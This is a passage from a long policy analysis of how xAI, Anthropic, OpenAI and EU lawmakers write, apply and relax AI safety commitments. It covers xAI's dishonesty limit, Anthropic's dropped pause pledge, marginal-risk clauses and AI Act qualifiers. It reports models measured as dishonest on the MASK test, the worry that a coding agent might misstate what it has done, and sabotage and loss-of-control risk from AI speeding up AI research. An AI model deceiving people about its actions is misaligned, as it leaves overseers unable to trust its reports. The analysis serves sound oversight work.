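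The best reply to xAI is that it adopted the limit to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, and Gallagher argues that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent can edit files and run commands, so a false statement about what it has done could cause more harm than a false statement in a chat. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the watchdog AI Lab Watch also questions whether agentic coding falls outside the risk, and objects that xAI did not acknowledge the breach. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". However, xAI had itself published the number that revealed the violation.

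AI Lab Watch also thinks that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that 50 percent is too high a limit. If it is right about MASK, the coding model's 71.9 percent result is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. But a developer that finds its test uninformative can replace it before the next release. It still has to explain why it deployed a model that failed the test it had just adopted.

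### What the 49 percent measures

Grok Code Fast 1 was not the only model above the limit. The table gives the results from xAI's model cards.

| Model and date | Dishonesty rate | Below 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
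| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking, November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent, April 2026 | 27% on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, several agents, April 2026 | No result | Unknown |

Grok 4 Fast is a harder case for xAI to defend because it was not a specialized coding model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 63 percent when the model answered without reasoning first. Telling the model to be truthful reduced the rate to 54 percent, still over the limit, and xAI deployed the model without that instruction. xAI recommended that developers who especially needed truthfulness add the instruction and turn reasoning on. xAI could say that the model passed in its reasoning mode, but the framework has no rule that one passing mode is enough.

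xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that Grok 4.1 Thinking had a dishonesty rate of 49 percent, one percentage point below the limit. Gallagher mistakenly calls this figure an honesty rate just below the threshold. An honesty rate of 49 percent would have meant a dishonesty rate of 51 percent, and the model would have failed.

The model's measured dishonesty rate of 49 percent was one point below xAI's limit, a margin too small to mean much. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 52 percent. xAI's limit made no allowance for this uncertainty. It also allowed the newer model to be measured as more dishonest than Grok 4, which had scored 43 percent.

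### How xAI removed the limit

xAI repeated the 50 percent limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it updated on December 30 to comply with SB 53. From January 2026, therefore, a breach could in principle have led to a penalty. The next model in the table scored well below the limit, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a result only for its single-agent mode. xAI explained that MASK requires changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, and that these would interfere with the instructions for each agent in the multi-agent mode. That is a reasonable technical difficulty, but it meant that xAI deployed a mode without showing that it met the condition for deployment.

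xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, does not include the number. xAI still promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Eight days after the framework took effect, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the model's dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

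That rate was only 0.67 percent, well below the old limit, but the two figures aren't comparable because xAI had changed the grading so that answers in which a model was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lies. The change is sensible in principle, since playing a role isn't lying. But without a score for Grok 4.5 under the old method, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's behavior and how much from the new grading.

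### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could let models improve faster than people can make them safe. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company determined on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This made the disputed judgment less important, since Anthropic would do some of the safety work either way.

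When Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, it described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant progress in capabilities and that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

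Anthropic's reading may set a higher bar. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from additional computing power. If AI doubles the researchers' contribution, total progress rises by only 50 percent. Their contribution would have to triple for total progress to double. Unlike OpenAI with its autonomy condition, however, Anthropic settled the question publicly, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

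In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR also cited earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, though it admitted, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*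 (2026), was that models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best tests of research tasks, so those tests could no longer measure further progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi nevertheless praised the company for disclosing a lot of information that it could have withheld, some of it alarming.

### A threshold met on expectation

METR published two assessments in November that cast doubt on the August conclusion. It had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

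On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if a doubling is observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

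METR's estimate leaves open whether Anthropic could also have declared the threshold met based on observed progress. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to define and grade. But METR also compared recent progress with a period that ended in late 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by then, double that period's pace would be more than double the pace before the speedup. Relying on expectation let Anthropic act without resolving these questions or having to say that its August judgment of current models had been wrong.

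Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate their own work. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check that evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment. Still, METR had seen the evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. No outside reviewer had been able to do that when Google launched Deep Think.

### Why a number did not settle the question

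Of the three triggers, xAI's was the easiest to check and Google's the hardest. Anyone could compare xAI's result of 71.9 percent with its limit of 50 percent, and AI Lab Watch identified the breach within weeks. No such comparison could show whether Deep Think's improvement was "material" in Google's sense. The Future of Life Institute was therefore right to count missing numerical thresholds as a weakness in safety frameworks. But xAI's number didn't determine which models and modes it covered, how to grade the test, or what would happen after a failure. xAI deployed two products that exceeded the limit and later removed the limit.

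Anthropic's conduct fits the critics' view less well. It declared a threshold met when it could have kept arguing that its evidence was inconclusive. But the declaration may have restricted the company much less than it would have a year earlier, because Anthropic had since removed its commitment to pause. Karnofsky had predicted that people would judge thresholds more honestly if crossing one no longer forced a company to stop, and this case is consistent with that prediction. Outside scrutiny may also have contributed to the decision, since METR's assessment had appeared only five days before the filing.

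The word "expected" also helped, because it let Anthropic act before it had proof. A similar trigger for Google might require an assessment whenever an update could plausibly have increased a model's dangerous capabilities. But a developer that wanted to avoid the assessment could say it expected no such increase, and outsiders would find that expectation even harder to disprove than a test result.

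## Commitments that depend on rivals or can be rewritten

A developer may escape a commitment even when the wording and trigger are clear. It can reserve the right to lower its safeguards when a rival is less careful, rewrite the commitment, or keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law requires it to follow.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's first safety framework had no marginal-risk clause. The company added one in April 2025, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares it with similar provisions at five other companies.

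The clause applies if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability but lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It may then lower its own safeguards for that capability only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

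OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's model is dangerous before it can relax its safeguards, which is a real restriction. It has treated its own models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out, so in both cases uncertainty keeps the safeguards in place.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could learn enough about a rival to apply such a clause reliably. The rival may publish test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare, and may keep some safeguards secret. If OpenAI overestimated the rival's model or underestimated its safeguards, OpenAI would weaken its own protection by mistake. The companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would make these comparisons.

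OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. Its argument is most plausible for a determined terrorist, who needs only one poorly protected model and will search for one. It is much weaker for accidents such as harmful health advice, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. Criminals might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

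OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how protective the rival is. European transport regulators instead use the existing state of the art as the baseline. Under a French principle that Williams and colleagues cite, a new system must be at least that safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

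### Clauses built into the threshold

The other companies' provisions differ in where they introduce the comparison with rivals. The table shows the wording that Williams and colleagues found in October 2025.

| Company | What it compares | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model and its safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Anthropic | A rival that has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
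| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The level of security |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe could happen without "this particular model" | Whether the model meets the threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including models with published weights | The assessment of added capability |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, possibly including other models | Whether the added help is "material" |

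Anthropic's clause had grown broader. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting. From October 2024 it applied if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

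Google DeepMind, by contrast, wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that sentence in September. Meta's phrase "this particular model" suggests that a rival's equally capable release could put Meta's model below the threshold. When Meta decides how to release a model below the threshold, it also weighs the model's benefits. If it released such a model with light protection, other companies could cite that model under their own clauses about rivals.

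As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, since it promised to announce any such step. It is much weaker evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because if one of them decides that a model adds little to what is already available, the model stays below the threshold, and outsiders may never learn that a rival's product affected the result.

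### How small increases add up

Even if each company applies such a clause carefully, the total risk could still rise substantially. Suppose a rival releases a poorly protected model, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe reaches 1 percent. Five other companies each regard a relative increase of up to 10 percent as too small to be meaningful. The first lowers its safeguards, which raises the chance to 1.1 percent. The second measures from that new level and raises it to 1.21 percent. After the fifth company, the chance is 1.61 percent, and if all five do the same with their next models, it reaches 2.59 percent.

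The result depends on what the companies measure against.

| How companies measure the increase | After five changes | After ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each may add a tenth of the current risk | 1.61% | 2.59% |
| Each may add a tenth of the original 1 percent | 1.5% | 2% |
| All share one allowance of a tenth of the original 1 percent | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Only the shared allowance stops the increase, and it would require the companies to coordinate or a regulator to divide the allowance among them. Williams and colleagues call the gradual increase a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn of a sudden one, in which one careless release leads many companies to lower their safeguards at the same time. If all five companies in the example did so, each assuming the others would not, the chance would jump from 1 to 1.5 percent.

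OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow this process but might not stop it. A company with 100 times as many users as its rival could add a lot of risk even if it were slightly more careful. And if another company that had made no such promise later became the least careful, OpenAI could compare itself with that company instead.

### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

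Anthropic rewrote its whole framework without ever announcing that it was using its marginal-risk clause. In the 2023 version, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. It later summarized the framework as a promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language.

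According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a more modest set and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

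Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, now requires the company to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both depend on rivals and involve "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
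| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or soon to have them, can make that argument | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one of them cannot make that argument | No |
| The evidence is unclear | No |

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. The third row may be the most common in practice, since Anthropic has several close competitors and only one of them has to be careless for it to apply. When it is unclear what a rival has done, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, whereas Anthropic's imposes no duty to wait.

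It is not certain that Anthropic has a highly capable model. On November 10 it declared its research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The first row of the table also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November declaration may be enough to make that row relevant. But the duty would still depend on clear evidence of a lead.

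Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work should go ahead. The officer also rules on what the policy means. If a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the risk report. This procedure is stricter than OpenAI's, but the chief executive and the officer can avoid it by concluding that the comparison played only a minor role.

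### Reasons for the change and what Anthropic added

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its tests turned out to be too ambiguous to provide that evidence, and American politics shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky's concern about the pressure on staff who judged thresholds was a further reason.

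If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have had to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. GovAI thinks this would have tempted the company to make that argument even when it was false, which is one reason GovAI preferred an open change of policy. GovAI also pointed out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and called for audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

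Anthropic replaced the pause with disclosure requirements. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge a high absolute risk even if rivals would create most of that risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

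An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request an outside review of any report, though the results may stay private. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can be critical. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

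The other addition is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was for the company's own method of finding ways around its filters to match everything that participants in its public bounty program could find. Anthropic reported meeting this goal on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target date. So a nonbinding goal can lead a company to do safety work, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

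### Earlier amendments close to a deadline

Anthropic's changelog and version history record several revisions before version 3.0 that relaxed a duty the company had found difficult or would soon have to meet.

| Date | Earlier duty | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models at least every three months | Six months, after one round of tests finished three days late |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped, two months before Anthropic activated level 3 |
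| May 2025 | Protect level 3 models from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Sophisticated insiders excluded too, in the month Anthropic activated level 3 |
| July 2026 | Show the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance | Show it to at least 200 employees |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said that the three-month schedule had made teams rush their tests, and that the level 3 dangers came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, not from a few employees stealing one. These reasons are plausible, and some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a public report.

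The timing is still a problem for anyone relying on the policy. A developer learns most about the burden of a duty just before it has to comply, so sincere corrections and convenient ones tend to come at the same time. In July 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, explaining that it would not consider the threshold met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing overall progress by as much. METR's doubts concern the models Anthropic had a week later. The new definition may well be better, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those models would have met the old one.

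### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which since 2023 had also included some form of escape clause in case rivals acted recklessly. Anthropic therefore did not breach the policy's text when it removed the commitment to pause. Critics reply that people had relied on much more than the text.

Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects evidence of how Anthropic employees described the policy's commitments. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read it. Hubinger also cited a commitment to set conditions for halting after level 3 by the time the company reached that level. The March 2025 revision dropped a very similar commitment. Oliver Habryka,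 who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

Hubinger's defense is that he described where the lines were and did not claim that they would never move. That is a fair reading of a single comment, but it is less convincing as an account of how the company presented its policy, because a promise to pause reassures people only if they expect the company to keep it when it would rather not. GovAI, which largely accepts Anthropic's reasons, agrees that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

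The disagreement is partly about what follows from breaking a promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026. Anthropic may have been right to withdraw the policy, but on this evidence it did break a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, since senior staff encouraged people to rely on the policy and the company withdrew it before it could be tested.

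Zvi expected the new policy to let Anthropic proceed almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models.

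The delay shows that a company may hold back a product without a binding promise to do so. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a delay would seriously harm the company. The pause affects release, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had not written the delay into its policy as of December 2, when its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

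### Why the companies keep two documents

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its policy, to comply with SB 53 and published it shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, separately from its Preparedness Framework, and published it on May 28, 2026.

Anthropic said its voluntary policy would reflect what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. It also wants to keep that policy focused on the most serious dangers instead of adding every legal obligation to it. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar reason, saying that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific laws.

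Separating the legal documents from the voluntary ones has some merit. If a state could fine a company for missing any goal it announced, the company would probably announce fewer. The legal documents also cover some dangers the voluntary ones leave out. OpenAI's includes incidents much less deadly than those in its voluntary document, and Anthropic's covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which its voluntary policy no longer lists as separate categories of risk.

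But the legal documents can require less of the company. OpenAI's governance framework uses the word "appropriate" 14 times, with quite different effects.

| What "appropriate" leaves open | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether or when to act | 7 | Updating a model's risk report "as appropriate" |
| How much protection to provide | 5 | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Whom to contact | 2 | Reporting an incident to "appropriate authorities" |

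The last group is harmless because OpenAI must still report to whichever authorities the law names. The five uses about protection matter most because they concern safeguards, security and safety margins. The text also contains "practicable" once, and OpenAI limits other steps with "if necessary", "if needed" and "as needed". Counting qualifiers misses some of the weakest passages. For example, OpenAI begins its section on outside experts with "We may solicit and obtain input", which imposes no duty.

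### One danger, two duties

The effect of having two documents is clearest at the most dangerous level of hacking capability, which OpenAI calls Critical in one document and Tier 3 in the other but defines in almost identical words.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Development | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
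| Deployment | Requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Barred while the risk is unacceptable, unless added safeguards sufficiently minimize it |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code |

The two documents contain similar duties about deployment, but only the voluntary one includes the duty to halt, which OpenAI had to interpret when it paused some work on Astra in August. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so California would find it hard to seek that penalty over a failure to halt. State lawyers might argue that the two documents form one framework, because OpenAI writes that "together" they describe its practices. They could also use SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or consumer law, as in the November lawsuit.

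The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would face the same obstacle today, because OpenAI left the disputed passage on misalignment safeguards out of its governance framework.

### What SB 53 requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval and doesn't have to show that the new version is as protective as the old one.

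The 30-day deadline also runs from the date of the change, so a company could weaken a testing duty on March 1, release a model on March 2 and tell the public on March 31. A prosecutor might argue that the published version still applied on the day of the release, but the law doesn't clearly settle this. Anthropic promises earlier notice of changes to its voluntary policy. It must publish the new version on or before the day a change takes effect, and the board must approve the change after consulting the trust. OpenAI adopted the law's 30-day deadline for its governance framework, and presents material updates to two boards or board committees "for oversight".

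These rules can still discourage some changes. A company has to give its reasons in writing, and if it misstates the danger, it may violate the law's ban on misleading statements. Journalists and employees can also compare the old and new versions. Anthropic's claim that the law ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" is suitably modest.

The little evidence available suggests that publicity alone doesn't stop companies from weakening their commitments. xAI dropped its 50 percent limit on dishonesty in June, while California's SB 53 was in force. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and explained the decision at much greater length than the law would have required. But because the promise was in its voluntary policy, Anthropic probably didn't have to justify the change to the state.

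## How the EU AI Act's qualifiers are read and who reads them

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but only EU lawmakers can amend the AI Act. They did so in July 2026, when they postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. The Act also has many qualifiers of its own, and companies are the first to apply them.

A system counts as high-risk if it is meant for a listed use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic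 risk.

### Who judges each qualifier

| Duty | Qualifier | Decides first | Can review | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks (Article 9) | "In as far as technically feasible" | Provider | Regulators, courts | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Use good data (Article 10) | "To the best extent possible" | Provider | Regulators, courts | The system's intended purpose |
| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | "As appropriate and proportionate" | Provider, then the organization using the system | Regulators, courts | Risk, autonomy and context of use |
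| Be accurate and secure (Article 15) | "Appropriate level" | Provider | Regulators, courts | Intended purpose and the state of the art |
| Control systemic risks (Article 55) | "Adequate level" of cybersecurity | Model developer | AI Office, EU courts | The Code of Practice, for companies that sign it |

National market surveillance authorities regulate most high-risk systems, and can ask for a provider's documentation, test its system and order changes. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an independent certifier before sale, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

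A qualifier may cover only part of a duty. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The qualifier applies to errors and gaps, which all large datasets have, but not to relevance or representativeness. A provider that trained a hiring tool on applicants from one country and sold it in a very different one couldn't excuse itself by showing that it cleaned the data as well as it could.

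Article 14 leaves most of the design of human oversight to the provider but adds one firm rule. If a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

Article 15 gives no figures for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This gives customers and regulators a number to check, although the provider largely chooses the metric. Article 55 puts no qualifier on the duty to mitigate systemic risks, but it also sets no end point, so someone has to decide how much mitigation is enough.

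### How far "technically feasible" goes

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The final text, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires them to do so "in as far as technically feasible". Legal scholars disagree about whether the change lets a provider refuse a measure because it costs too much.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and each rejection does €2,000 of harm. Rebalancing the training data would prevent 300 of these rejections, and rebuilding the ranking model would prevent another 200.

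| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Required if cost is irrelevant? | Required if benefits must exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | €50,000 | €600,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild the model | €900,000 | €400,000 | Yes | No |
| Prevent every wrongful rejection | No known method | €2 million | No | No |

The wording favors the stricter reading, since "technically" would be an odd word for a limit based on money. Parliament also proposed an explicit test of reasonableness for this paragraph, but negotiators dropped it. However, Article 9 asks for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, and one of the Act's aims is to support innovation. A court could rely on those passages to take cost into account.

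On either reading, the risk that remains must also be one that "is judged to be acceptable", so infeasibility alone doesn't excuse a provider. If the tool still rejects 500 qualified people after every feasible improvement, and that is judged unacceptable, the provider can't lawfully sell it. The Act doesn't specify who makes this judgment, so in practice the provider makes it first.

A less conspicuous limit in Article 9 may matter more. The article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes the risks that are hardest to control from the whole risk management process, including the test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would favor the systems that pose those risks.

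### Leaving the high-risk category

A provider can avoid all these duties if its system isn't high-risk. For the listed uses, the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exit for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies if the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
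- detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under a listed use

Software that converts job applications into a standard format would probably qualify under the procedural condition, while software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption. The four conditions give an outsider more to check than "significant risk" alone would, but words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" still need interpretation.

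The provider makes the decision and must document its assessment before putting the system on the market. It also has to register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid those requirements, the authority can also fine the provider.

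A rule like Article 6(4) would have changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by requiring OpenAI to document, before the release, why it thought the model fell outside the duty to report on misalignment safeguards. A provider's judgment can still be wrong under such a rule, but there is a record of its reasoning from before anyone complained.

### What the Omnibus did to the exit

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to make the exemption easier to use. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed ending registration for systems that use it. Lawmakers rejected that part, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. In the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form.

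Providers that treat a system as not high-risk no longer have to list the countries where they have marketed it or give "a short summary of the grounds" for treating it that way. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which lists what providers must submit, shows both deletions, and Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the earlier wording. Providers must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on.

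The public can therefore see that a company claims its recruitment software performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why the company thinks so. If the software's purpose is described blandly, a harmless sorting tool and a covert ranking tool could have very similar entries. Authorities can still obtain the full assessment, but they have to suspect something first, and the summary would have helped them decide where to look. The change probably saves providers very little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway.

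### Later dates and unchanged designs

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for listed uses, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products. The postponement covers Article 6, so no provider has yet had to document its use of that article's exemption.

Lawmakers said that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The change resembles Anthropic's revisions close to a deadline. The reasons were genuine, but it relaxed a duty just as that duty was about to become a burden. The EU at least made the change through a public legislative process in which the companies that benefited had no vote.

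The Commission had proposed delaying the rules until it decided that standards and other support were ready, with the later dates as a limit. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so providers can plan for a known day and the Commission can't make the rules start earlier or later. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure to amend.

Another provision could delay the rules for much longer. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Omnibus recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later identical units. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring system on December 1, 2027, can therefore keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities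 must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

Commercial software changes often, which limits the value of this exemption. Yet the provider will be the first to decide whether an update is "significant", much as Google decided whether Deep Think's improvement was "material". The exemption may also give the provider a reason to put off a redesign that would make the system safer.

The Omnibus weakened one duty outright, in Article 4. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures that "support the development" of such knowledge, and are explicitly not required to guarantee a particular level.

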